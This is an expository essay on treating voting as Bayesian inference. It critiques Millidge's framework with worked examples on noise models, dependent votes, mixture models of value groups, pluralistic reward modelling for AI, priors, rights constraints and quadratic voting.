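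All these results rely on independence. Without it, any rule qualifies, even one that elects the alternative with the *fewest* first places. In the model for that rule, an election where c has the fewest first places is possible only if c is the best alternative, and likewise for a and b. In the 60 votes, c has the fewest first places, with 18, so the posterior probability that c is best is one for any prior that gives c a probability above zero.

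The absurdity comes entirely from the likelihood, which implies that 60 people coordinate to give the best alternative few first places. A group that calls its rule Bayesian therefore still needs evidence that people make the kinds of mistakes its model describes.

### Whether simple noise leads to majority voting

In *Preference Aggregation as Bayesian Inference* (2023), Millidge remarks that simple kinds of error, "such as Bernoulli or Gaussian noise", lead to essentially a majority vote. This is right for Bernoulli noise but mostly wrong for Gaussian noise.

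With Bernoulli noise, each vote is either right or wrong, as in the Condorcet jury theorem. Pivato extends the argument for the majority's choice to more than two alternatives. If each voter names one alternative and is equally likely to name any of the wrong ones, the alternative with the most votes is the best guess. This holds even if voters are right less than half the time. With three alternatives, it is enough for each voter to name the best one 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 30 per cent.

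If votes are numbers with Gaussian noise, the most likely true value is their average. Millidge's votes are probabilities, so suppose that two voters give A 0.6 and B 0.4, and a third gives A 0.1 and B 0.9. A majority favours A, but A's average probability is only 0.43, so the estimate favours B. The average matches an ordinary vote count only if every voter puts all her probability on one outcome. If the probability of an error instead falls exponentially with its size, the median is the best estimate. The median for A is 0.6, which agrees with the majority.

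Gaussian noise doesn't lead to majority voting for rankings either. Pivato treats each ranking as a list of evenly spaced points and assumes roughly Gaussian errors in those points. The most likely ranking is then the one whose points are closest to the candidates' average points, which is the Borda ranking. For the 60 votes, the Borda ranking is bac, whereas plurality elects a.

### Voters who are not equally reliable

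In the models so far, every voter has the same chance of error. If a group knows that some members judge better than others, the likelihood can include this, and the weights follow from Bayes' rule. A vote from someone who is right 90 per cent of the time multiplies the odds in favour of their choice by 0.9/0.1, or 9, while a vote from someone who is right 60 per cent of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is why Young weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. A voter who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is right 30 per cent of the time gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other side.

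With these weights, Young's central bank decides correctly 92.7 per cent of the time. With equal votes it does so only 87.7 per cent of the time, less than the 90 per cent that either of its two better members would achieve alone.

Pitis and Zhang (2020), in *Objective Social Choice*, consider groups that know how much experience each voter has, but not how often she has been right. In their model, voters learn about the alternatives by sampling them, as diners learn about restaurants by eating in them. If voters report the average quality they found, each report should be weighted in proportion to the voter's number of samples. A report from someone who has eaten at a restaurant nine times should get nine times the weight of a report from someone who has eaten there once.

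If voters report only the difference between two alternatives, the best weight for a vote also depends on how evenly the voter's experience is split between them. When both alternatives are equally variable, this weight is proportional to mn/(m + n), where m and n are the numbers of times the voter has sampled each one. This formula gives 2.5 for ten meals split evenly between two restaurants, but 0.9 for nine meals at one and one at the other. Pitis and Zhang found that rules based on such counts outperformed simpler ways of weighting votes by experience.

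Like Young's weights, these make sense only for estimating a fact. They are also hard to set when nobody has a track record. A group could estimate each member's reliability from how often she agrees with the others, but it would then give the least weight to anyone who was right when most people were wrong.

### Votes that are not independent

Copied votes are a greater danger to the calculation than unreliable ones. Suppose 100 people, each right 60 per cent of the time, vote 60 to 40 for A. If they all judged independently, the odds are about 3,300 to 1 in favour of A. But if A's 60 supporters all copied one commentator, who is also right 60 per cent of the time, while B's 40 supporters judged independently, there is only one judgement for A and 40 for B. The odds are then 1.5³⁹ to 1, or about 7.4 million to 1, in favour of B.

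To get the probability of all the votes, we multiply the probability of the first by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Once we know what the commentator thinks, each copied vote is certain to match it whether A or B is better, so its factor is one in both cases and it doesn't change the odds. If we instead treat the votes as independent, we count the same judgement 60 times.

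Partial dependence has a smaller effect but still limits how accurate a large electorate can be. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n votes is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 votes are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a million to just under ten.

The likelihood can represent dependence between voters' opinions, but the ballots don't show who influenced whom. Sixty people who independently support an option fill in the same ballots as 60 who copied someone else, so the group has to get this information elsewhere. Voters' opinions usually aren't independent, and a model that allows any kind of dependence can justify any voting rule. The group therefore needs a specific account of how its members' opinions are connected, with some evidence for it.

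### What a comparison of models can test

When the right likelihood is uncertain, Millidge proposes using the data to help choose it. In Bayesian model comparison, a group treats each model as a hypothesis, calculates how probable the actual votes were under it, and puts more trust in the models under which they were more probable. Millidge expects this to eventually "converge on a good model."

For example, we can compare the best-fitting veto model of the 60 votes with a baseline in which voters fill in their ballots at random, so each of the six rankings has a probability of 1/6. Under the veto model, b is the best alternative and voters put it last one-sixth of the time. Each of the four rankings that don't put b last then has a probability of 5/24, which is 1.25 times the baseline, and each of the two that do has a probability of 1/12, which is half the baseline. Fifty votes don't put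 b last and 10 do, so the votes are 1.25⁵⁰ × 0.5¹⁰, or about 68, times as probable under the veto model as under random voting.

This figure flatters the model, because nobody knew beforehand that b would be the best candidate for the truth. Averaging over a, b and c as possible truths reduces it to about 23. The same calculation for the other models gives these results:

| Model | Most likely answer | Best fit, compared with random voting | Average over the possible truths |
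|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Borda | b | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Mallows | bca | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| Veto | b | 68 | 23 |

Even the averages overstate how well the models fit, since they use the noise level that best fits these votes. Three of the models still fit no better, or hardly better, than assuming that people ranked the policies at random. A group about to adopt the Kemeny rule on the assumption that its members share a roughly correct view of the truth would learn from this that its votes contain little sign of a shared ranking. The one clear pattern is that few people put b last. A model with several kinds of voter might explain the votes better still.

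However, such a comparison tests only how well a model predicts votes, not whether it estimates the right thing. In the veto model, b is best and voters perceive this imperfectly. Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes but people want different things. Five in 24 sincerely hold each of the four rankings that don't put b last, and one in 12 holds each of the other two. If the voters are a random sample of this population, every possible set of ballots has exactly the same probability as under the veto model. Therefore, no number of votes could show whether the minority is mistaken or merely outnumbered.

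Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, similarly argue that however carefully a group selects its model, assuming a correct answer may be "fundamentally flawed" where people have legitimate differences of opinion. They give AI alignment as an example. Their alternative method picks a voting rule without this assumption. It randomly splits the voters into two groups, applies each candidate rule to both groups, and counts the pairs of alternatives that the two resulting rankings order differently, with ties counting as half a disagreement. After many random splits, it picks the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

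In one example, equal numbers of people vote abc, acb and bca, and the method chooses between plurality and veto. Alternative a has twice as many first places as b, and c has none, so plurality usually ranks the alternatives the same way in both halves of the votes. Each alternative has the same number of last places, so if veto ranks one alternative above another in one half, it ranks them the opposite way in the other. On average, the two halves' rankings disagree on at most 1.31 of the three pairs under plurality and at least 1.5 under veto, so the method picks plurality.

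When Berker and colleagues generated votes from known statistical models, their method picked the corresponding maximum likelihood rule where it could. A group can therefore get some of the benefit of the right model without specifying it. But because the ballots determine the rule, moving an alternative up on some ballots can make the method switch to a rule that ranks it lower. Berker and colleagues prove that no method of picking rules can always avoid this if it treats voters equally and responds symmetrically when every voter's ranking is reversed.

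Consistency is also easier to achieve than accuracy. A rule that ignored the votes and always returned the same ranking would be perfectly consistent, so Berker and colleagues allow only rules that treat all voters and all alternatives equally. That restriction does not address mistakes that voters share. If every voter takes her ranking from the same newspaper, the two halves will agree completely under any sensible rule, whether or not the newspaper is right.

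## Modelling people who hold different values

The vote models described so far assume that all voters are trying to find the same truth. If some voters want something else, the models treat their different values as mistakes. Millidge suggests assuming several sets of values instead. He adds a hidden label, z, for each voter's value group, and infers the labels from the votes along with the model's other unknowns.

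### A hidden label for each voter

His formula is

p(U*, z | V) ∝ p(V | U*, z) · p(U* | z) · p(z)

The last factor, p(z), is the probability that a voter belongs to group z before anyone has seen her vote, so it reflects the size of the group. The middle factor, p(U* | z), is the prior for what members of that group value, and p(V | U*, z) is the model of how they vote. To get a posterior for U* alone, we add up the results for all the groups:

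p(U* | V) = Σ p(U*, z | V), summed over z

Millidge writes an integral, which also allows for a continuous range of groups.

Read literally, the formula has one label for all the votes at once, which would put the whole electorate in the same group. To do what Millidge describes in words, each voter needs her own label and each group needs its own values. If a share π₁ of voters hold values u₁, a share π₂ hold values u₂, and so on, the probability of a single vote v is

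P(v) = π₁ P(v | u₁) + π₂ P(v | u₂) + …

and the probabilities of separate votes multiply as before. Statisticians call this a mixture model. It describes different values only if U* varies from group to group. If p(U* | z) is the same for every z, the groups may share one truth and differ only in how they misperceive it.

Suppose the 60 votes come from two value groups, each with its own Mallows model. In a close fit, about 32 per cent of voters belong to a group whose members all vote abc. The votes of the other 68 per cent vary around a shared ranking, bca, with a dispersion of about 0.52. This makes the 60 votes about 2.6 million times as probable as under random voting, whereas the best Mallows model with a single group made them only 6 times as probable. Some of this improvement comes from having more numbers to adjust, but the factor is still at least 70,000 when we average over all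 36 possible pairs of shared rankings.

The model also gives each voter a probability of belonging to each group. Someone who voted abc has an 82 per cent chance of being in the abc group. Otherwise, they belong to the bca group and ranked the policies abc by mistake. The remaining 37 voters all belong to the bca group, including the 18 who put training programmes first. The model treats these 18 as having meant to put longer sentences first. If they actually object to harsh punishment, the model should have more than two groups.

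In 2008 the statisticians Claire Gormley and Thomas Brendan Murphy fitted a mixture model to Irish ballots and opinion polls, using a model related to Plackett–Luce for each group, and found voting blocs that reflected party, ideology and the candidates' profiles. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes similar methods now available to AI developers. These methods estimate which type of person gave each answer while training a separate model for each type.

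### Merging the groups again

Summing over z combines the groups into a single distribution. In the two-group model of the 60 votes, a randomly chosen voter's group favours b with probability 0.68 and a with probability 0.32, so a decision rule that picks the most probable answer chooses b. The abc group loses even though the model identifies it and estimates its size and preferences.

Dividing the voters differently can change the winner. If we treat everyone with the same first choice as one value group, the groups have 23, 19 and 18 members. The largest favours a, so a wins. Whoever decides how many groups to look for can therefore influence the result without changing any ballots. Model comparison gives some protection against this, but it selects the groups that best predict votes, which may not be the groups that deserve separate consideration.

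A minority can still prevail when groups are weighted by size. In the earlier vote on proposal A, a rule that averages utilities favors the 40 opponents because they would lose more in total than the 60 supporters would gain. The group can apply this rule only if it knows how much each side has at stake.

Bayes' rule doesn't require merging the value groups, so the people aggregating preferences can stop at p(U*, z | V), which describes each group separately, and choose openly how to combine them.

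### Learning one person's values from a few answers

To combine people's values openly, a group first needs to know what those values are, but most people answer only a few questions. Estimating each person's values separately gives erratic results, while pooling everyone's answers erases the differences between people. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that individuals' values vary around a population average, and it moves each person's estimate towards that average, but less so the more she has told us. Statisticians call this partial pooling or shrinkage.

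In 2018, Richard Kim and colleagues applied a hierarchical Bayesian model to answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They modelled each person's answers as trade-offs between a few moral considerations and assumed that people in the same group weigh these similarly, so that they could usefully estimate one person's values from only a few answers.

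Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies the idea to people who rate chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Some raters use the whole scale and others only part of it, and some give higher scores in general. Raj therefore takes the score from a shared reward model and converts it into a prediction for each rater with a straight line. The slope and starting point of each rater's line come from the formula

estimate = ω × (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (population average), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

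Here τ² is the variance between raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's own estimate. If the two are equal, the result lies halfway between the rater's own estimate and the average. If she has rated so few responses that V is three times τ², her own estimate gets a weight of one-quarter.

Raj tested this on 1,394 raters from PRISM, a public dataset with participants from 75 countries. A single line for all raters gave a typical error of 25.5 points in predicting a new rating. A separate line for each rater reduced the error to 23.7, and adding shrinkage reduced it to 23.3, 8.6 per cent below the single-line error. But most of the gain comes from learning how generous each rater is, and that part appears even if the reward model's scores are shuffled. The method also didn't work with some other models. In one test, it made predictions worse for two of three models related to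 Meta's Llama.

The method gives no information about which response a rater prefers. An upward-sloping line leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so accuracy in predicting choices between two responses stayed at 68.3 per cent. Raj's raters differ in how they use a scale, but a method for finding different values has to let people rank the same responses differently.

Shrinkage can also make estimates less accurate for unusual people. If someone has answered only a few questions, the model places her closer to the average than her answers alone would. This is sensible when values cluster around the average, but if a population consists of two opposed camps, the average may match nobody. It would then make more sense to shrink each estimate towards the person's own camp. Demographic categories may be a poor way to identify such groups. Of six characteristics that Raj tested, including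 age, education and political orientation, only gender had a statistically reliable link to how people used the scale, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in their starting points.

### Inferring values first and voting afterwards

A group that has a model of each member can predict how each would vote on a question they have never seen, and then count the predicted votes. Researchers call this virtual democracy. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues built such a system for self-driving cars from the Moral Machine answers of 1.3 million people. They fitted a model to each person and averaged these into one model of society, which the system used to choose the option a voting rule would pick.

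*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) gives each person a separate reward model and combines their preferences only through a vote. The developer learns a small number of scoring functions that together capture how people's preferences vary. Each person's reward model is a weighted sum of these functions, so modelling a new person requires estimating only a few weights. Freedman cites evidence that as few as ten comparisons can be enough. To answer a question, the AI system generates several candidate responses, a jury of these personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As society's values change, the developer recruits new participants and estimates their weights, but keeps the same scoring functions.

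Freedman tried this on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Each person gave positive or negative weight to six moral considerations, such as care, equality and respect for authority. The people in each century were divided into two camps. In the sixteenth century, for instance, three-quarters were traditionalists and the rest were reformists. The inferred models ranked 86 to 91 per cent of pairs of responses the same way the simulated people would.

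Freedman then drew 200 juries of 30 members for each of three questions and compared four voting rules. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jurors came from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, plurality and instant-runoff voting (the single-winner form of the single transferable vote) most often chose one response, while the Borda count and Copeland's rule most often chose another. The experiment is small, and Freedman set the simulated people's values by hand, so it can't show how often the rules would disagree with real people. But it illustrates why the voting rule should be chosen openly, since the choice matters most when people strongly disagree.

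Even when the voting rule is open, inferring people's votes can change who wins. In the 60-vote election, plurality elects a, which has 23 first places. If we replace each voter's ranking with the shared ranking of her more probable group in the two-group model, there are 23 votes for abc and 37 for bca. Plurality then elects b, because the 18 people who actually chose c are counted as voting for b. A group that uses predicted votes therefore needs a way for people to check and correct the votes cast in their name.

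AI systems can sometimes avoid a single collective decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that train several reward models, each for a different part of the population. A system can then show a user several answers, pick the one that suits her, or draw one at random so that each view appears in proportion to its support. These options work for a recipe or a poem, but not for a decision that binds everybody, such as a city's choice of policy.

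### What one comparison per person cannot show

All these methods need data that show who disagrees with whom, but developers often discard that information. In a typical dataset for training language models, people choose between two responses and the developer doesn't record who made which choice, so the data amount to one anonymous comparison per person.

Suppose 100 people each choose once between A and B, and 50 choose each. They may all be indifferent and have chosen by tossing a coin, or they may come from a population in which half strongly want A and half strongly want B. If we draw people at random, each answer is A with probability one-half in both cases, independently of the others. Every possible list of answers is therefore equally probable under the two explanations, and collecting a million more answers in the same way would not help us distinguish them. Statisticians say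 that the data do not *identify* the population.

The difference can affect the decision. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but a group that prefers to spread benefits evenly might multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. For two people, this gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second. To apply such a rule, the group has to know whether people are divided.

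When two camps hold opposite values, their combined votes may not show what they disagree about. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, consider a population in which half the voters have exactly the opposite values to the other half. Any question splits this population 50–50, whether or not it concerns the issue that divides them.

Condorcet's 60 votes avoid this problem because each ballot is a full ranking, which links three comparisons by the same person. The head-to-head totals alone (33–27, 42–18 and 35–25) would also fit an electorate of 15 abc voters, 8 acb, 25 bca, 2 bac and 10 cab. In that electorate the largest bloc votes bca, nobody votes cba, and b, rather than a, has the most first places.

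According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), when people must choose between responses A and B, their disagreement may reflect lasting differences between them, answers that the format did not allow, or both. For example, someone who finds the two responses equally good, or equally bad, still has to choose one.

### What extra information reveals

A little more information from each person can separate the two populations. In this table, the indifferent people choose at random and the others always choose what they want:

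| What the group records | 100 indifferent people (on average) | 50 who want A and 50 who want B |
|---|---|---|
| One choice each | 50 A, 50 B | 50 A, 50 B |
| Two choices each | 25 AA, 25 AB, 25 BA, 25 BB | 50 AA, 50 BB |
| One choice, marked if strong | No strong preferences | All preferences strong |
| One choice and the time taken | Slow answers | Fast answers |

Asking the same question twice may not work in practice because people remember their answers, but related questions can serve the same purpose. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They represent each voter's values as an arrow in a space of features, and each question as an arrow from the second response to the first. A voter chooses the first response if the two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart.

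One answer per voter is enough to find the average voter. Suppose that we go through all the possible questions and write down the question's arrow whenever a voter would answer "first", and zero whenever she would not. The average of everything we have written down, zeros included, points in the same direction as her own arrow, but is shorter by a known factor, c. (In two dimensions, c is 1/π.) Averages can be taken in any order, so each question can go to a different person:

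average voter = (1/c) × average over all questions of (share answering "first" × question's arrow)

To learn how much voters' values vary around this average, we need products of two answers from the same person, which show whether people who give one answer also tend to give the other. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons from each of enough voters determine the entire distribution of values. A developer who already collects several answers from each person can therefore learn much more by recording which answers came from the same person.

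The proof assumes that people's utilities depend linearly on the features, and that the developer can produce a pair of responses that differ in any desired direction. It also gives every voter's arrow the same length, so nobody cares more overall than anybody else. This last assumption matters because people can make the same choices with different amounts at stake. In the vote on proposal A, people would have made the same choices if the 60 supporters had stood to gain 2 each and the 40 opponents to lose 1 each, but the total effect would have been +80 instead of −20. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes learning the average reward from anonymous preferences as impossible, but Ge and colleagues can find the average voter from one comparison each because they assume that stakes don't differ.

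Asking people to report strong preferences reveals more. Under similar assumptions, Ge and colleagues show that one such answer per person is enough to identify the whole distribution. This holds for almost any definition of "strong", as long as everyone uses the same one. Raj's results are a reason to doubt that they would, since raters differ in how they use a scale.

Another remedy is to ask people to pick the best of three options. Suppose half a population ranks them abc and half ranks them cba. Every pair of options then splits 50–50, just as it would in a second population where all six rankings were equally common. But nobody in the first population would pick b as the best of the three, while a third of the second would. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that best-of-three choices can reveal how people's preferences for different options are correlated, which pairwise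 comparisons cannot. This result also depends on assumptions about how utilities vary.

Response times can be recorded without asking people extra questions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in psychology. In this model, a choice is a random walk that starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed v, the difference in utility. The person chooses when the walk reaches a boundary at b or −b. The probability of choosing either option then follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the average time to choose also depends on v. If b is 1, the average time is 1 unit for an indifferent person and about a third of a unit for someone with a v of 3 or −3.

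Echenique and colleagues convert each choice and the time it took into an estimate of v, then average the estimates. They prove that this average approaches the population's true average preference even if each person answers only once and anonymously. The method allows for differences in how strongly people feel, but it does not recover the full distribution of values, whereas collecting two comparisons per person does.

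They tested the response-time method on 98 people who chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of the preferences estimated separately for each person. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate that used response times pointed within about 4 degrees of the target, compared with 6 to 7 degrees for a standard Bradley–Terry estimate. The improvement is modest, and choosing between two rewards is simpler than comparing two long texts, where people spend much of the response time reading.

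The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning that everyone is equally cautious. Someone with a boundary of 2 and a clear preference (v = 2) takes just as long on average as an indifferent person with a boundary of 1. If one camp deliberates more carefully than the other, the method would treat that camp's caution as a sign of weak preferences and give its members too little weight.

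## Setting the prior and the constraints

A prior has the same effect as extra votes added to the count. In the earlier example, three voters are each right two-thirds of the time, so each vote doubles the odds on the option it supports, and prior odds of 4 to 1 for b are worth two votes. The voters split two to one for a, which leaves b one vote ahead. If the voters were right only 60 per cent of the time, each vote would be weaker evidence, and the same prior would be worth about 3.4 votes.

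The same holds for rankings. Under the Mallows model, a prior that multiplies a ranking's probability by φ for each pair on which it differs from abc has the same effect as one extra abc ballot. A prior worth three such ballots would make abc the most likely ranking in the 60-vote election instead of bca, because it adds six disagreements to bca's 76 and none to abc's 80. Condorcet's model, as Grossi presents it, starts by assuming that all rankings are equally likely beforehand, which amounts to adding no extra ballots.

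### The prior in a film ranking

The film database IMDb ranks 250 films by its users' scores out of ten. It used to publish the formula, which it called a "true Bayesian estimate". A copy posted online as *Bayesian Rating algorythm* gives it as

weighted rating = v/(v + m) × R + m/(v + m) × C

Here R is the film's mean rating, v is its number of votes, and C is the mean across all films, then 7.0. The constant m is 25,000, which is also the minimum number of votes for a place on the list. The formula gives the mean that a film would have if 25,000 more people had each rated it 7.0. Take two imaginary films:

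| Film | Votes | Mean rating | Weighted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 30,000 | 9.2 | 8.20 |
| Old favourite | 1,000,000 | 9.0 | 8.95 |

The newcomer would need about 196,000 votes at the same mean to overtake the old favourite.

Shrinking an uncertain estimate towards an average is sound, and Raj's formula for raters of chatbot responses has the same form, but no plausible belief about films would justify shrinking ratings as much as IMDb does. In a standard model, m should equal the variance of individual ratings of one film divided by the variance between films' true averages. If users typically differ from a film's average by 2 points, and the averages typically differ by 1 point, m should be 4. A value of 25,000 would be right only if the averages typically differed by about 0.013 points, yet the first 25 films in IMDb's *Top 250 movies* range from 8.6 to 9.3. IMDb's prior is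 better understood as a policy of favouring films with large audiences. Xia (2016), in *Bayesian Estimators As Voting Rules*, mentions users who call the list unfair because a film they admire ranks too low.

### Symmetry and the veil of ignorance

Millidge suggests that a group might build symmetry into its prior, among other things. Symmetry among alternatives is fairly easy to arrange. Xia proves that with a uniform prior, a Bayesian estimator treats all alternatives alike if renaming them leaves the vote model and the loss function unchanged. Even then, whoever draws up the list of alternatives has some influence. If training programmes are one of three crime policies, a uniform prior gives them a one-third chance of being best. Splitting them into two slightly different programmes raises the chance that one of them is best to a half.

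Symmetry among persons is harder to impose. Suppose Ann and Bob have to divide some money, and the prior assigns probability one-half to "Ann should get all of it" and one-half to "Bob should get all of it". Swapping their names leaves this prior unchanged, but every answer it allows is very unequal. To guarantee equal treatment, the group must exclude any value of U* that would change if Ann and Bob swapped places.

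Millidge also mentions the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose principles as if they did not know which member of society they would be. Suppose one policy gives three people 4 units of welfare each, and another gives them 9, 9 and 0. Harsanyi, who imagined an equal chance of being anyone, would pick the second because its average is higher, at 6. Rawls would pick the first because the worst-off person gets 4 instead of 0. A prior can favour either answer, so whoever sets it has to choose between Rawls and Harsanyi first.

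### Rights that enough votes can remove

Millidge uses the prior mainly to protect rights. Suppose the group starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against violating a right, and each voter is correct 60 per cent of the time, so each vote for violating it multiplies the odds in favour by 1.5. A net lead of 17 votes multiplies those odds by 985, which is not quite enough to overturn the prior. A lead of 18 multiplies them by 1,478, which is enough.

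*On the significance of the absolute margin* shows that, in the Condorcet jury model, the posterior depends on the voters' competence, the prior and the margin, but not on the proportion of votes or the size of the electorate. If competence and the prior are fixed, a lead of 18 gives the same posterior whether the vote is 39 to 21 among 60 voters or 500,009 to 499,991 among a million. Constitutions that require a two-thirds majority instead demand a lead of 20 among 60 voters but more than 333,000 among a million. The paper therefore questions the usual definition of a special majority as a proportion, although it notes that one can resist the argument if voters are better at recognising one kind of truth than the other.

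A stronger prior doesn't help much, because multiplying the prior odds by 1,000 adds only about 17 votes to the lead required to overturn them. A lead of 568 votes overturns prior odds as high as 10¹⁰⁰ to 1.

Part of the weakness comes from assuming that the votes are independent. If everyone who votes to violate the right is copying one commentator, their votes count as one and reduce the odds only to about 667 to 1. More fundamentally, rights exist largely to protect people from what a majority wants, and the likelihood should not treat votes cast for gain as evidence that violating a right is correct.

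### Ruling something out completely

A group that wants firmer protection can give any violation of the right a prior probability of zero. Zero times any likelihood is still zero, so no number of votes can raise the probability. Statisticians usually advise against priors of zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

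Suppose the designers of the 60-vote election believe that longer prison sentences breach a right, so they give zero probability to every ranking with b first. Under the Mallows model with φ = 0.5 and equal priors for the other rankings, the posterior probability of abc rises from 6 per cent to more than 99.99 per cent. If longer sentences do not breach a right, the designers have mistakenly excluded the ranking that the votes best support and made another one look almost certain.

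Millidge's alternative is a hard constraint, which the group applies after calculating the ordinary posterior. If the constraint bans every value of U* that breaches the right, and the group picks the closest permitted distribution by the usual measure, the final probabilities are the same as with a zero prior. The practical advantage is that the group also has the unconstrained posterior, in which bca has a probability of 94 per cent. That figure is a warning that either the voters or the designers have made a mistake. The votes still cannot lift the ban, so someone needs the authority to amend it.

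Absolute protections can also conflict. If every alternative breaches some right on the list, zero priors rule out all of them, and the constrained problem has no solution. Very low but nonzero priors would still let the group find the least bad option.

### The optimisation term by term

Millidge puts the constraint and a preference for caution into one formula. The group looks for the distribution q that makes this total as small as possible:

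D(q ‖ p(U* | V)) + α · reg(q) + λ · constraint(q)

The first term measures how far q is from the posterior, p. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q log(q/p). This is zero when the two distributions are identical, so without the other terms the answer is the posterior.

The second term is a regulariser, a penalty for some undesirable feature of q, and α sets its strength. Millidge's example rewards high entropy. Entropy, −Σ q log q, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If reg(q) is minus the entropy, the solution raises each posterior probability to the power 1/(1 + α) and rescales the results to add up to one. With α = 1, this means taking square roots. In the 60-vote election with φ = 0.5, that lowers the probability of bca from 94 to 78 per cent and raises that of abc from 6 to 19. The order of the answers by probability never changes, so a group that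 picks the most probable answer gets the same result. A group that draws its answer at random from q has less protection for rights, because with α = 1 posterior odds of 1,000 to 1 against a violation shrink to about 32 to 1.

Suppose that constraint(q) in the third term is the total probability that q gives to violating a right, and that there is no regulariser. If the designers fix λ in advance, the solution multiplies the posterior probability of every violation by e^(−λ) and rescales, just as a prior would. Setting λ to 6.9 is equivalent to prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against a violation, and the same lead of 18 votes overturns it.

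With a true Lagrange multiplier, the designers set a limit, such as a total probability of at most 1 per cent for violations, and solve for the λ that meets it instead of fixing λ in advance. Once the limit binds, each further vote for a violation raises λ by log 1.5, or about 0.41, which exactly cancels the vote's effect. A total ban corresponds to an infinite λ.

The result, q, no longer represents what the group has learned from its votes. Rights concern what a group may do, so it would often be simpler to remove the forbidden actions from the list of alternatives and leave the probabilities unchanged.

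### Two meanings of high entropy

Millidge wants high entropy for the sake of caution, but in his framework this could mean the entropy of the posterior over possible values of U* or the entropy of U* itself, which is a distribution over outcomes.

Suppose a city has to divide its crime budget among police, prison sentences and training. It might believe that only one of these works and give each a one-third chance of being the one. Or it might be certain that the best plan is to spend a third on each. The average recommendation is an equal split in both cases. But in the first case, an equal split would certainly waste two-thirds of the money, so the city should be willing to pay for research into which option works. In the second case, it has no reason to pay for research because it is already certain of the best plan.

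The regulariser increases uncertainty of the first kind. A group that wants compromise should instead use a prior that favours even values of U*. A common choice is the Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters again act as imaginary ballots. Suppose U* is the true shares of support for a, b and c, and the group counts only first choices, which split 23, 19 and 18. With one imaginary ballot for each alternative, the estimated shares are 38, 32 and 30 per cent. With 100 each, they are 34, 33 and 33 per cent. The second prior makes the estimate more even but less uncertain, because the group behaves as though it had counted 300 extra votes.

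### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, people buy votes with points, and the cost is the square of the number of votes, so two votes cost four points and three cost nine. Millidge interprets this as a further constraint on the posterior that favours broad outcomes, and thinks other increasing cost functions would work as well as the square.

The square matters because, according to Lalley and Weyl's *Quadratic voting*, only a quadratic cost makes the price of one more vote rise in proportion to the number already bought. A voter keeps buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to her. If a vote's value to her is proportional to what she has at stake, the number she buys is too.

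In the earlier vote on proposal A, 60 people each gain 1 and 40 each lose 2. Under quadratic voting, each opponent casts twice as many votes as each supporter, so A loses by 80 to 60, in line with total welfare. If casting n votes took n³ points instead of n², the number of votes would be proportional to the square root of the stake. The opponents' total would then be 40 × √2, or about 57, and A would win. Quadratic voting gives the right result only if the points have some other use, such as votes on later questions. Otherwise, everyone would use all their points on A and the result would be an ordinary 60–40 majority.

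Millidge is right that rising costs encourage people to spread their votes, but the outcome need not be broad, since a yes-or-no decision still goes entirely one way. In Bayesian terms, quadratic voting changes the likelihood, because it gives people a reason to reveal how much they care, which rankings can't show. Collusion can weaken quadratic voting, since one person pays 16 points for four votes, while two people who agree to buy two each pay only 8 in total. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, estimates that such problems usually reduce efficiency, though only slightly in plausible cases.

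### Who sets the prior

*Balancing Producer Fairness and Efficiency via Prior-Weighted Rating System Design* (2022) describes the prior in an online rating system as a "design choice" of the platform. It takes the prior's shape from market data and sets its strength with a single number that the platform can adjust. Past data are a reasonable guide to product quality but a poor guide to rights, because a prior based on earlier votes would give earlier majorities extra votes. When developers train a language model on human comparisons, the base model can act as the prior, which gives some influence to whoever chose its training text.

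The voters could set the prior themselves, but they would need a voting rule to do it. Stating the prior's strength in ballots would help, because people who can't say whether 1,000 to 1 is the right prior may still have a view on whether a lead of 18 votes should be enough to override a right.

Publishing the prior also has a drawback. In *How one-star and ten-star votes break IMDb's user score*, Follows analysed 85 million votes and found unusually heavy voting at the extremes for more than 10 per cent of films. IMDb now calculates its user scores with a secret method, and Follows thinks it should stay secret because the details would help people manipulate the scores. People can inspect and dispute the assumptions, as Millidge hopes, only if the designers are willing to reveal them.

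Some voting rules contain no prior, stated or unstated. Millidge claims that they all do, in response to the charge that designers are imposing their own values. The claim is true of Condorcet's method, which assumes equal prior probabilities. But Conitzer and Sandholm found that only some common rules give the most likely answer under independent votes, and Xia proves that the maximin rule is not a Bayesian estimator at all, so it has no hidden prior.

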